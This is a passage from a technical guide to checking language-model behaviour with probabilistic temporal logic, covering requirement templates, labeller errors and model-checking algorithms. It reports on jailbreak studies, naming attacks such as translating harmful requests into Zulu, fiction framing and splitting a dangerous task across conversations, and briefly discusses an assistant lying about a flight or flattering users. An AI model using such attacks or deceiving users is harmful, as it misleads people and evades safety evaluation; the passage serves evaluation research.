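Persistence is the absence pattern with the scope "after Q until R", although the 1999 catalogue doesn't list it among its eight patterns. After refusing, the model must not comply until the user gives a new and relevant reason. This exception is necessary because a pharmacist who explains why she needs to know a dosage may deserve an answer that the model first refused. But it is also an obvious loophole, because if the labeller accepts any claim to be a pharmacist as a new reason, a model that gives in to everyone who makes the claim will satisfy the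 formula.

The table's formula for bounded existence negates the claim that a later payment exists, so it is true on a finite run whose only payment is the last action. The natural alternative, G(pay → X G ¬pay), also means that no payment follows another, but it is wrongly false on such a run because "next" is false when no next step exists.

*Property Specification Pattern Notes*, the guide to adapting the 1999 catalogue, explains that a blank can hold a description more complex than a single proposition. Putting a temporal formula in a blank is riskier. Dwyer and colleagues found 13 requirements with "eventually P" in the blank of "always P". On a finite run, the resulting formula, "always eventually P", requires only that P hold at the last step.

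### One probability or a nested one

The response template can carry a probability in two places:

P≥0.99[G(sign → F≤3 referral)]

P≥1[G(sign → P≥0.95[F≤3 referral])]

The first formula limits the share of conversations in which some sign of self-harm goes without a timely referral. The nested formula requires a referral to be likely from every point where a sign appears. The single-probability formula was stricter in the earlier example of a dialogue with ten requests, because small chances of failure added up, but it can be much more lenient when the trigger is rare.

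Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations contain a sign of self-harm, and that none contains more than one. In 0.8 per cent of all conversations the sign is explicit, and the model gives a timely referral with probability 0.7. In the other 0.2 per cent the sign is veiled, and the model gives a timely referral with probability only 0.2.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| P=?[G(sign → F≤3 referral)] | 0.996 |
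| Probability of a timely referral, given a sign | 0.6 |
| Probability of a timely referral, given a veiled sign | 0.2 |
| P=?[G(sign → P≥0.95[F≤3 referral])] | 0.99 |

The model fails 40 per cent of the users who show a sign of self-harm, yet it easily meets the limit of 0.99 on the whole formula. The nested formula is correctly false, because neither kind of sign leads to a referral with probability at least 0.95. But if a developer relaxes the outer bound from 1 to 0.99, the nested formula becomes true, because 99 per cent of conversations contain no sign.

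With an outer bound of 1, a single conversation, however rare, can make the nested formula false. That is appropriate if the developer wants a guarantee for every user. The probability given a sign is more useful for measuring progress between two versions of a model, preferably with separate figures for explicit and veiled signs.

All these probabilities also depend on what users write, which the model's token probabilities don't determine. An evaluator has to fix the user's messages in advance, simulate the user or draw conversations from a collection.

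### Vacuous success

A formula is vacuously true on a run if the situation it regulates never arises. For instance, G(sign → F≤3 referral) is true of a conversation about cooking. Dwyer and colleagues note that a requirement is also true when the events that delimit its scope don't occur. These verdicts are correct for the individual runs, but if such runs make up most of a formula's probability, it is a mistake to read that probability as evidence that the model behaves well when the situation does arise.

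The six-state chain from the first section shows how large the effect can be. "No harm before a warning", ¬harm W warn, holds with probability 0.845. Of this, 0.755 comes from runs with no harm, most of them refusals. Only the run "start, comply, warn, harm", with probability 0.09, contains both a warning and later harm. Harm has a total probability of 0.245, so when harm occurs, a warning comes first in only 0.09 / 0.245 ≈ 37 per cent of cases.

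The remedy is to report a conditional probability together with the probability of the trigger:

P(¬harm W warn | F harm) = P((¬harm W warn) ∧ F harm) / P(F harm) = 0.367

P(F harm) = 0.245

The conditional probability is the probability that the trigger and the behaviour both occur, divided by the probability that the trigger occurs. PCTL has no operator for it, but two ordinary queries give the numerator and the denominator. The numerator query joins two temporal formulas inside one P operator, so it needs a tool that accepts LTL formulas, such as PRISM. If the trigger has probability 0, the conditional probability is undefined, and the report should state that the check never tested the behaviour.

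Both numbers are necessary, as a second model shows. It refuses with probability 0.95 and, like the first, turns harmful after 5 per cent of its refusals. When it begins to comply, it never gives a warning and its output always becomes harmful.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| P(¬harm W warn) | 0.845 | 0.9025 |
| P(F harm) | 0.245 | 0.0975 |
| P(¬harm W warn, given F harm) | 0.367 | 0 |

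The second model scores higher on a requirement about warnings, although it never gives one. The conditional probability shows this, but that number alone would make the second model look worse overall, even though it causes harm less than half as often.

The choice of trigger also changes the result. If we condition on the model beginning to comply, instead of on harm, the probability that no harm comes before a warning is 0.6. This measures how often the model warns in time once it starts to help, whereas conditioning on harm measures how often the harmful runs included a warning. Conditioning on compliance is also easier, because an evaluator can compute the probability by starting the chain at "comply". Conditioning on harm requires complete runs, since nobody knows at the start which will end in harm.

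The trigger causes the most trouble in the persistence template, because a model that never refuses anything satisfies "does not reverse a refusal" with probability 1. Training a model on this score alone could therefore make it less safe. The report should give both the share of harmful requests that the model initially refused and the share of those refusals that it did not later reverse.

Rare triggers make the conditional probability hard to estimate. If 1 per cent of conversations contain a sign of self-harm, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten. If the model makes a timely referral in six of those ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. The evaluator can instead collect conversations that all contain a sign and let the model continue from there. This gives a better estimate of the conditional probability, but the evaluator still needs data from ordinary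 use to estimate how often signs occur.

### Threshold, scope and horizon

When a requirement can fail only if its trigger occurs, the probability of the whole formula follows from the other two:

P(requirement) = 1 − P(trigger) × (1 − P(requirement | trigger))

The right threshold for the whole formula depends on how often users show signs. If signs appear in 1 per cent of conversations and the developer wants a timely referral in 95 per cent of those cases, the threshold has to be 1 − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.9995. A threshold of 0.99 would accept a model that never gives a referral. On a test set in which every conversation contains a sign, the model from the earlier example would score 0.6 instead of 0.996. It is simpler to set the threshold on the conditional probability, which stays the same as long as the mix of explicit and veiled signs does.

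Most of the difficulty with scopes is at their start and end. In Dwyer and colleagues' catalogue, a scope includes the step where it starts but not the step where it ends. Under this convention, a rule that an agent must not read a password file between login and logout forbids reading it at the login step but not at the logout step.

"Between" and "after … until" differ when the closing event never comes:

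G((login ∧ F logout) → (¬read U logout))

G(login → (¬read W logout))

If the agent never logs out, the first formula is true no matter what the agent reads, because no complete interval exists. The second formula still applies until the run ends. Language model runs often stop early, because the user leaves or the model reaches a length limit, so "after … until" is usually the safer choice.

Even published templates need testing. The linear temporal logic formula that Dwyer and colleagues print for "after Q, P occurs only after S" is satisfied if the requirement holds after any one occurrence of Q. Suppose that an agent must not issue a refund after a complaint until a manager approves. The customer complains, the agent issues a refund without approval, the customer complains again, and nothing else happens. The formula is true because of the second complaint. To make the requirement start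 at the first complaint, one can write:

¬complaint W (complaint ∧ (¬refund W approval))

The horizon involves two limits, the time allowed for a response and the length of the whole check. In the referral template, user messages also count as steps, so F≤3 covers only two replies by the model. If each reply contains a referral with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the probability of a timely referral is 0.6 when the limit allows one reply, 0.84 for two and 0.99 for five. A generous limit can make a model that is slow to refer users look reliable, and for a user in danger the right limit may be a single reply.

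The length of the check matters because a trigger can occur too close to the end. If a check covers 20 messages and the user writes first, a sign of self-harm in the user's last message leaves room for only one reply. If that reply contains no referral, the run violates the requirement under LTLf, even though the template allows two replies. The evaluator can continue such runs for a few more messages, or exclude those triggers and report their number.

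### Behaviour that templates miss

A template can express only what the labeller can recognise in a run. Deception is hard to capture because it depends on what the model represents as true. Suppose a travel assistant tells a customer that a flight is full when seats are available. The statement is a mistake if the model represents the flight as full, but deceptive if it represents seats as available. The text is the same in both cases, so any labeller that uses only the text gives both runs the same labels, and every temporal formula has the same value on both.

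G ¬false-statement is therefore a requirement of accuracy. It catches honest mistakes along with lies, and it misses an answer that misleads the customer using only true statements. A closer substitute is possible when the run records what information the model received. If a lookup returned free seats, the assistant should not claim that the flight is full until another lookup gives a different result:

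G(seats-free → (¬claim-full W new-lookup))

A violation shows that the assistant contradicted its own information, though it may have misread the lookup. A labeller could also use a classifier trained on the model's internal states, but the formula would be only as reliable as that classifier.

Templates for single runs can't express some other behaviours because these involve more than one run. To find out whether a model agrees with users in order to please them, an evaluator has to compare its answers to the same question from users with different opinions. HyperPCTL can express this comparison. Similarly, if someone splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions and asks each in a new conversation, every run satisfies G ¬harm.

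### Translating requirements with a language model

Language models can also write the formulas. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tests this in separate stages. Lifting replaces the phrases that stand for propositions with placeholders, so "you have an apple until you eat it" becomes "prop1 until prop2". Translation turns the lifted sentence into a formula. Grounding then matches each placeholder to a condition that exists in the system being checked. For example, a placeholder for "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" is matched to search(wine_glass).

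The benchmark covers search and rescue, traffic lights and a warehouse. Its sentences are generated from 43 pairs of sentence and formula templates. Each requirement comes with one run that satisfies it and one that violates it. The table gives accuracy in per cent. NL2TL, nl2spec and NL2LTL are three existing translation systems, and each end-to-end row combines one of them with the best components for the other stages.

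| Stage | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating lifted sentences, with NL2TL | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grounding every proposition in a requirement, best result | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| End to end, with NL2TL | 54.4 | 60.1 | 46.2 |
| End to end, with nl2spec | 34.8 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| End to end, with NL2LTL | 35.4 | 38.4 | 26.2 |

The best system handled the temporal structure well, and nearly all its loss in accuracy came from grounding. The end-to-end figures may be too high. For the warehouse, 46.2 per cent of the formulas count as correct, although the best grounding method matched all the propositions in only 13 per cent of cases. All but one of the end-to-end figures equal the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both example runs, and a wrong formula can still pass both. However, the GPT models tested were small, the newest being GPT-4.1-mini,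 so current models may well do better.

Some errors come from ordinary words. English and colleagues included "avoid" as an action in the search-and-rescue tasks because people also use it to mean "never", so a translator has to decide whether "avoid the gas leak" is a proposition or a temporal operator. The sentences can also be ambiguous. One begins "If deliver aid to the safe rescuer holds" and doesn't say whether the rule applies always or only once, but the reference formula applies it at every step.

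*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical mistakes in grammatically valid formulas: a wrong proposition or argument, a wrong temporal operator, a wrong time interval, and an operator that covers too much or too little of the sentence. Its method decides whether to accept or withhold a formula, but doesn't correct these mistakes. One language model translates the formula back into English, and another judges whether the result agrees with the original requirement. The method also translates the requirement several times and measures how often the formulas are logically equivalent. It combines the two scores and sets the acceptance threshold using examples with known correct formulas.

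The scores identify wrong formulas much better in some settings than in others. When GPT-5.2 translated requirements into signal temporal logic, back-translation had an AUROC of 0.634 and agreement between translations had one of 0.655, where 0.5 is guessing. With a logic of spatial relations and a model trained for the task, the AUROCs were 0.871 and 0.867.

Wang and colleagues prove that the expected rate of wrong formulas accepted stays within a chosen budget if new requirements resemble the known examples. The budget is a share of all requirements submitted, including those for which the method withholds a formula. Suppose 40 per cent of translations are wrong and the budget is 5 per cent. With a score that perfectly separates correct formulas from wrong ones, the method could accept up to 65 per cent of the formulas. With a score that doesn't help distinguish them, it could accept only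 12.5 per cent, and 40 per cent of those would be wrong. A developer therefore needs to know the acceptance rate as well as the budget.

In their survey of agent verification, Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck. Of the 38 studies in the survey, 13 use temporal logic, the most common formal basis, and only one relies mainly on probabilistic models. These counts are approximate, because a repeated search found ten eligible earlier studies that the first had missed, including another probabilistic one. But they suggest that most formal requirements for agents still classify a run as right or wrong, even though the agents behave randomly.

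According to the survey, language models write grammatically valid temporal formulas more than 90 per cent of the time. Its best-known figures for correct meaning are 24.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 34.2 per cent for the best specially trained model, but these come from PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, and may not apply to temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks. A model checker can't compensate for this, because if the formula is wrong, a result of "no violation found" applies to a requirement that nobody intended.

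Testing a formula on a few short runs with known answers will reveal many of these mistakes, whoever wrote it. For "no deletion before confirmation", one run should contain a confirmation followed by a deletion, another only a deletion, and a third neither event. The third is easy to forget, but it is the one that reveals when a translator has used "until" instead of "weak until".

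## Labelling text and allowing for labelling errors

Even a correct formula gives a wrong result if the labels are wrong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested several ways of getting past the safeguards of three small open models. One method translated the harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. A keyword rule labelled 96.0 per cent of these attempts successful, a trained classifier 62.7 per cent and a judge model 2.7 per cent.

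The keyword rule counted every answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

### Four kinds of labeller

| Labeller | How it works | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| String match | looks for listed words or phrases | treats any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful |
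| Static analyser | applies fixed rules to program code without running it | misses a security flaw that no rule describes |
| Trained classifier | learns from examples that people have labelled | treats rude wording as harmful, or a dangerous answer in neutral wording as safe |
| Judge model | a language model follows written instructions | treats an answer that only looks helpful as harmful |

A string match is exact when the requirement is about the characters themselves, for example that an answer must not contain a particular customer's email address. Requirements about meaning usually need a classifier or a judge model, and the labels then depend on the details of the instructions. Nguyen and colleagues used the instructions from StrongREJECT, a published test. The judge decides whether the answer refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal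 scores 0. Any other answer scores the sum of the two ratings, minus 2, divided by 8. The researchers counted scores above 0.5 as harmful, so an answer rated 3 and 3 was safe and one rated 3 and 4 was harmful.

The judge was not always stricter than the classifier. When the attack wrapped the request in a science-fiction story, the success rate was zero according to the classifier and 37.3 per cent according to the judge. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a disagreement doesn't show which labeller is wrong, because the two may define success differently. To find out which is wrong, an evaluator needs a written definition of success and people to apply it to individual answers.

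A judge model that samples its verdict can also label the same text differently on a second run. *BEAVER* accepts only judges that run deterministically, so that each response has one fixed label.

### How much text to label at once

The labeller can assign a label after every token, sentence or turn, or once for the whole response. If it labels after every token, it still has to read all the text so far, because a tokeniser may split a name or a slur into several pieces.

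Some violations are irreversible. If an answer reveals a password at token 40, every continuation violates "never reveals the password", so a checker can stop there and count the whole probability of those 40 tokens as a violation. *BEAVER* includes an optimisation for such requirements.

Other violations depend on what comes later. An essay on racism may quote a slur in its first sentence and then criticise it. A labeller that reads only that sentence may flag the essay, while one that reads the whole text can recognise the slur as a quotation. Conversely, a harmless list of ingredients can become dangerous only once the instructions follow.

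Labelling only the complete response avoids these mistakes but loses the order of events. "Harm" can then be true only at the last step, so the labels cannot show whether a response satisfies a formula such as "no harm before a warning". Conversations pose a similar problem. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, notes that a model may refuse the final request after giving useful information in earlier replies, which a labeller that reads only the last reply would miss. A labeller that reads each reply separately could miss harm spread over several innocent-looking replies. It is safer to label each turn using the whole conversation so far.

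A labeller that is accurate on complete responses isn't necessarily accurate on their beginnings. StrongREJECT's instructions treat an answer with no specific information as a refusal, so a judge that follows them should label "Sure, the first thing you need is" as harmless, even if the rest of the response is harmful.

### How errors change a reported probability

Two numbers describe a labeller's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that it labels harmful, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it labels harmful. The reported rate of harm includes both the harmful runs that the labeller catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

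observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × false-positive rate

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, the results are:

| True rate | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0200 | 0.0209 |
| 0.245 | 0.2205 | 0.0151 | 0.2356 |

When harm is rare, with a true rate of 0.001, the observed rate is 0.0209, about twenty times too high, and 96 per cent of the flagged runs are harmless. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.0005, the observed rate only falls to 0.0204. In the running example, where the true rate is 0.245, the same labeller gives an observed rate that is almost right, but only because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out. They cancel completely at a true rate of one in six.

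*Escaping Alignment* (2026) measured the errors of two labellers, Granite and HarmBench. The study sent randomly altered versions of harmful prompts to a small Qwen model and ran both labellers on the four million answers. People then labelled 500 answers by hand. Of the answers that Granite flagged, 14 per cent were harmful, compared with 79 per cent for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest prompts, people found harm in 2 of 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged, so the rate of harm Granite reports on those prompts mostly reflects Granite's errors.

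Granite seems better than HarmBench at catching harm. Of the harmful answers that at least one of them caught, Granite flagged 85 per cent and HarmBench only 30 per cent. But 3 of 96 answers that neither had flagged were also harmful. If the same share of the roughly 3.8 million unflagged answers is harmful, both labellers missed more than 100,000 harmful answers, several times as many as they caught together. This estimate is rough because it rests on three cases, but it shows why people also need to label some of the answers that a labeller passes.

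A labeller's average error rate can be misleading when a check covers a single prompt. In the six-state chain, the safe refusal has probability 0.665. In a real model, one stock refusal may account for much of the probability of refusing. If one wording accounted for the whole 0.665 and the labeller flagged it as harmful, the reported probability of harm would rise from 0.245 to 0.91, even if the labeller's false-positive rate over thousands of prompts was 2 per cent.

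### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to judge models:

true = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the running example this is (0.2356 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.245. The denominator is called Youden's J. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires J to be nonzero, because a labeller with J = 0 flags harmful and harmless runs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

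An evaluator estimates the two error rates from runs that people have labelled. Suppose a labeller flags 20 of 1,000 harmless runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its false-positive rate is then about 0.013 to 0.031. If the observed rate is 0.2356, the corrected rate lies between 0.236 and 0.251, which is precise enough for most purposes. The correction is least reliable for rare harms, although that is where it is most needed. If the observed rate is 0.0209, the corrected rate may be anything from 0 to 0.009, and the formula can even return a negative number.

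A weak labeller also makes the corrected rate less precise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of this rate grows with 1/J², so halving J roughly doubles the width of the confidence interval.

The correction can also fail when an evaluator measures the error rates on one model and applies them to another. Fiedler tested judge models that marked exam answers as correct or incorrect. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, and a comparison using shared error rates ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, sharing error rates between a model with a J of 0.3 and one with a J of 0.6 gave worse results than not correcting. The alternative PPI++ makes an estimate from human labels on the tested model's own answers and uses the judge's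 verdicts only to refine it. It performed better with weak judges, but it needs new human labels for every model.

### Errors over many steps

Temporal operators can turn a small error rate into a large one. "Eventually harm" is true if the labeller flags any step, so every step is another chance for a false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per step and independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of fifty steps is:

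1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395

The labeller would wrongly report harm in 39.5 per cent of harmless runs. To keep that figure at 1 per cent, it could flag only about one harmless step in 5,000.

Nguyen and colleagues give the same calculation for an evaluator who draws fifty answers to each request and counts the request as a success if any answer is flagged. They also ran such an experiment, asking Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any attack. The keyword rule flagged at least one answer for every request, the classifier for 80 per cent of requests and the judge for 50 per cent. An informal reading by hand gave about 42 per cent.

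The figure of 39.5 per cent assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are. A labeller that mistakes one sentence about drug doses for dangerous advice will probably make the same mistake with the next. Suppose that all its false alarms occur in the 5 per cent of harmless runs that concern medicine, where it wrongly flags 20 per cent of steps. The average over all steps is still 1 per cent, but the labeller now wrongly flags only about 5 per cent of harmless runs. Depending on how the errors are spread across runs, this share can be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. The average per step is the same in all these cases, so an evaluator has to compare the verdicts on whole runs with human labels.

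Whether a labelling error makes a run look better or worse depends on the formula. A false "harm" label makes "never harmful" fail on a harmless run, but a false "report" label makes "the agent eventually reports what it did" hold on a run where it never does. With "no harm before a warning", one false "warning" label near the start means that any later harm no longer violates the formula.

### How well labellers agree with people

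Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six published labellers on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Two other studies checked their own judge models against human judgements: *SARSteer* (2025), on a defence for models that accept audio, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), on weaknesses linked to the language and time frame of a request.

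| Labeller | Answers | Agreement with people | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES, first set (Mu) | 400 | 92.3% | 5.8% |
| JADES, second set (Mu) | 330 | 95.2% | 3.9% |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 500 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 86.7% | about 13% |

*SARSteer* reports a false-positive rate of 3.7 per cent, but it divides the false positives by all 270 answers instead of by the harmless ones. Its other figures imply that only about 75 answers were harmless and that the judge flagged ten of them. The judge caught 98 per cent of harmful answers, but if only one answer in a thousand were harmful, it would still flag about 14 per cent of all answers as harmful.

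Agreement can look high simply because one label is much more common. In Mu's second set, 73 of 330 answers were harmful, so a labeller that called everything harmless would agree with people 78 per cent of the time. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with them 85.5 per cent of the time, but only 64.7 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful. Cohen's kappa allows for chance agreement: it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health counselling, a model agreed with human annotators on 78 to 87 per cent of items, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

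*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. People labelled 6,642 answers that several attacks had produced from four models and that an automatic judge had flagged. By the printed counts, 1,437 (22 per cent) were harmful, although the paper gives 22 per cent as the harmless share. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each model and attack, four other labellers did little better than chance on average. They might do better on ordinary output, because the selection removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to label. The result is also little evidence of how much harm labellers miss. But an attack that tries thousands of variants until a judge flags one will produce difficult cases like these.

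*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) reported better results, with the majority verdict of five judge models matching the human majority on 92.2 per cent of 500 answers, at a kappa of 0.82. Kappa among the people was 0.84, so there was little room for improvement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that performance also varied by subject, with judges better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

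### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often summarise tests like these as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained an answer labelled harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates often can't support claims that one system is safer or one attack stronger than another. To support such claims, the rates must validly measure quantities that are worth comparing.

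One study reported success rates of 0.89 for one attack and 0.31 for another. For the apparently stronger attack, it drew 392 answers per request and chose the most harmful, but for the other it drew only one. If each answer to a request has a 0.01 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent answers is 0.98.

Labelling errors can also make two equally harmful systems appear different if the error rates differ between them. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each, yet the reported rates of harm are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour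 of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models.

A temporal formula helps with the unequal numbers of answers, because it must specify which event counts and over what horizon. It doesn't help with unequal labelling errors, so two models checked with the same formula and the same judge can still get probabilities that aren't comparable.

### What a guarantee covers

*BEAVER* computes an interval that is certain to contain the probability of a response that the labeller accepts. If the labeller mistakes quotations in history essays for hate speech, the interval is still correct for the labeller's classifications, but it is no longer certain to contain the probability of actual hate speech. Kapoor and colleagues likewise state that their probabilities are conditional on the judge models they used.

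*BEAVER* argues in its defence that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so every evaluation must use some rule that a computer can apply, and that every verifier's guarantees are relative to a specification. Both points are true, and they are a complete answer when the rule is a string match on a known email address, because the label and the property are then the same thing. The defence is weaker for a judge model, because engineers can read an ordinary specification and argue about each clause, but nobody can list the texts that a judge model would flag. Engineers can only test the judge on examples, and an attack may lead to texts unlike any of them.

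If the total probability of mislabelled runs is at most δ, a guaranteed interval from L to U for the probability that a run is labelled harmful implies an interval from L − δ to U + δ for the probability that it is harmful. With δ = 0.05, an interval of 0.20 to 0.22 widens to 0.15 to 0.27, which is still informative. An interval of 0.001 to 0.002 widens to 0 to 0.052, which loses most of the precision. The value of δ has to be estimated from human labels on a sample of the same model's runs, so the interval for harm is a statistical estimate even when the interval for the label is exact.

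## Computing the value of a formula

The chain, its labels and the formula together determine the formula's value. How hard it is to compute depends mainly on whether the chain has loops and how much of the past the formula refers to. Some cases need only a few lines of arithmetic, while for others no algorithm exists.

### Backward induction

The six-state chain from the first section has no loops, so we can start from the states whose values are obvious and work back to the beginning. For "eventually harm", the state "harm" has the value 1 and "safe" has the value 0. The value of every other state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities:

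warn: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

comply: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

refuse: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

start: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.245

This method, backward induction, uses each transition once. Listing all the runs can take far longer when different routes lead to the same state. Suppose a dialogue has 20 turns with two possible states at each, and either state can lead to either of the next two. This dialogue has over a million runs but only 78 transitions. In a tree of token sequences, no two routes lead to the same state, so the saving disappears.

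For an "until" formula φ U ψ, the computation changes in two ways. Every state where ψ is true gets the value 1, and every state where both φ and ψ are false gets 0. For ¬harm U warn, "warn" gets 1 and "harm" gets 0. "Safe" also gets 0, because no warning can follow it. "Comply" has the value 0.6, and "start" has 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

With a step limit, the calculation takes a fixed number of rounds. For F≤k harm, we give the "harm" state the value 1 and every other state 0. We then update all the values k times, each time replacing a state's value with the weighted average of its successors' previous values. This works even if the chain has loops.

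### Nested formulas

A program evaluates a nested PCTL formula from the inside out. For the earlier example, P=?[F P>0.5[F harm]], the program first computes the probability of harm at every state, as above, and compares each result with 0.5. "Comply" and "harm" pass, so it gives them a new label, "risky". It then treats "risky" as an ordinary proposition and computes F risky:

start: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.335

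If the inner condition is "at least an even chance", with ≥ instead of >, "warn" also counts as risky. The result is still 0.335 because every route to "warn" goes through "comply".

Each P operator requires one calculation over the whole chain, so five of them take roughly five times as long as one. If the program only approximates the probabilities, comparing them with the inner threshold needs care. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) computes a lower and an upper limit for each state and accepts the state only if every value between them meets the threshold. If the limits for "warn" were 0.4999 and 0.5001, the state would pass neither P>0.5 nor P≤0.5, although one of the two must be true. Negating the inner formula could then turn this undecided case into a wrong "true".

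### Chains with loops

Agents often retry. Suppose that at each attempt an agent tries again with probability 0.6, succeeds with 0.3 and fails for good with 0.1. Backward induction can't start, because the value of the state "trying" depends on itself. But we can write this dependence as an equation, with x for the probability of eventual failure:

x = 0.6x + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1

The solution is x = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. A larger chain has one such equation for each state whose value is still unknown, and standard methods for linear equations solve them together.

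Before solving the equations, the program has to find the states that cannot reach the target and set their values to 0. Otherwise, the equations may have many solutions. For example, if an agent alternates between drafting and revising forever, the two equations require only that both states have the same probability of failure. The values 0, 0.4 and 1 all satisfy them, although the agent never fails. A backward search from the target finds every state that can reach it, and all the others have probability 0. A second search finds the states with probability 1, which are those that cannot reach a probability-0 state without passing through the target first. Both searches depend only on which transitions the chain has, not on their probabilities, so their results are exact.

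Sometimes a system includes choices that can't be assigned probabilities, such as whether a user accepts a refusal or insists. The model is then a Markov decision process (MDP), and for the worst case, the equation for a state takes the largest value over the available choices. Suppose that insisting after a refusal raises the probability of harm at "refuse" from 0.05 to 0.2. The worst-case value at the start is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35. Linear programming can solve such problems, but value iteration, a method of repeated approximation, is faster in practice and more common (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025, *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*).

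### Value iteration and when to stop it

Value iteration gives the target the value 1 and every other state 0, then applies the equations repeatedly. For the retrying agent, the value of "trying" rises from 0.1 to 0.16, 0.196 and 0.2176, and converges to 0.25. The value after k rounds is the probability of failing within k steps, so the values approach the answer from below.

The obvious rule is to stop when a round changes no value by more than some small amount, such as 0.000001, but this can stop the computation far too early. The rule works well for the retrying agent, because the remaining error is always 1.5 times the latest change. Now suppose an agent mostly waits. At each step it fails with probability 0.0000005, succeeds with probability 0.0000015 and otherwise keeps waiting. Like the retrying agent, it eventually fails with probability 0.25. But the first round changes the value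 by only 0.0000005, so the computation stops and returns 0.0000005.

In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) show that this happens in real tools. They gave the model checkers PRISM and Storm a small MDP for which the correct answer is 0.75. With the precision set to 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the set precision. With 10⁻⁸, they returned 0.7497. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), until a few years earlier nobody had a reliable stopping rule for this basic problem, and all model checkers used rules without a guarantee.

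Interval iteration solves this problem by running a second calculation that starts from 1 instead of 0. The true probability always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are close enough. For the retrying agent, the upper values are 0.7, 0.52, 0.412 and so on. The gap shrinks by 40 per cent per round, and 26 rounds are enough for an error below 10⁻⁶. On the MDP that both tools got wrong, interval iteration gave a correct result but took about 300,000 rounds.

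Quatmann and Katoen's own method often needs fewer. It keeps track of two probabilities for each state: that the run has reached the target within k steps, and that it is still undecided. The eventual probability is the first plus whatever the undecided runs contribute later. To bound that contribution, the method divides, for each undecided state, the probability of having reached the target by the probability of having been decided either way, and takes the smallest and largest of these ratios. The retrying agent has only one undecided state, so both limits are exact after a single step:

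0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25

On their benchmarks, the method was about 20 per cent faster on average than interval iteration.

### Formulas that need a memory

The state of the chain doesn't always contain enough information to evaluate a formula. For example, suppose that at every step an agent reads a file with probability 0.4, obtains the user's confirmation with probability 0.3, deletes a file with probability 0.1 or finishes with probability 0.2, whatever it did before. After reading a file, the agent is in the same state whether or not the user has confirmed, but deleting a file at the next step may be allowed only if the user has confirmed.

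A finite automaton supplies the missing memory. For "no deletion before confirmation", ¬delete W confirm, it needs three states:

| Automaton state | After a confirmation | After a deletion | After any other step | Accepts if the run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | confirmed | violated | waiting | yes |
| confirmed | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed | yes |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | no |

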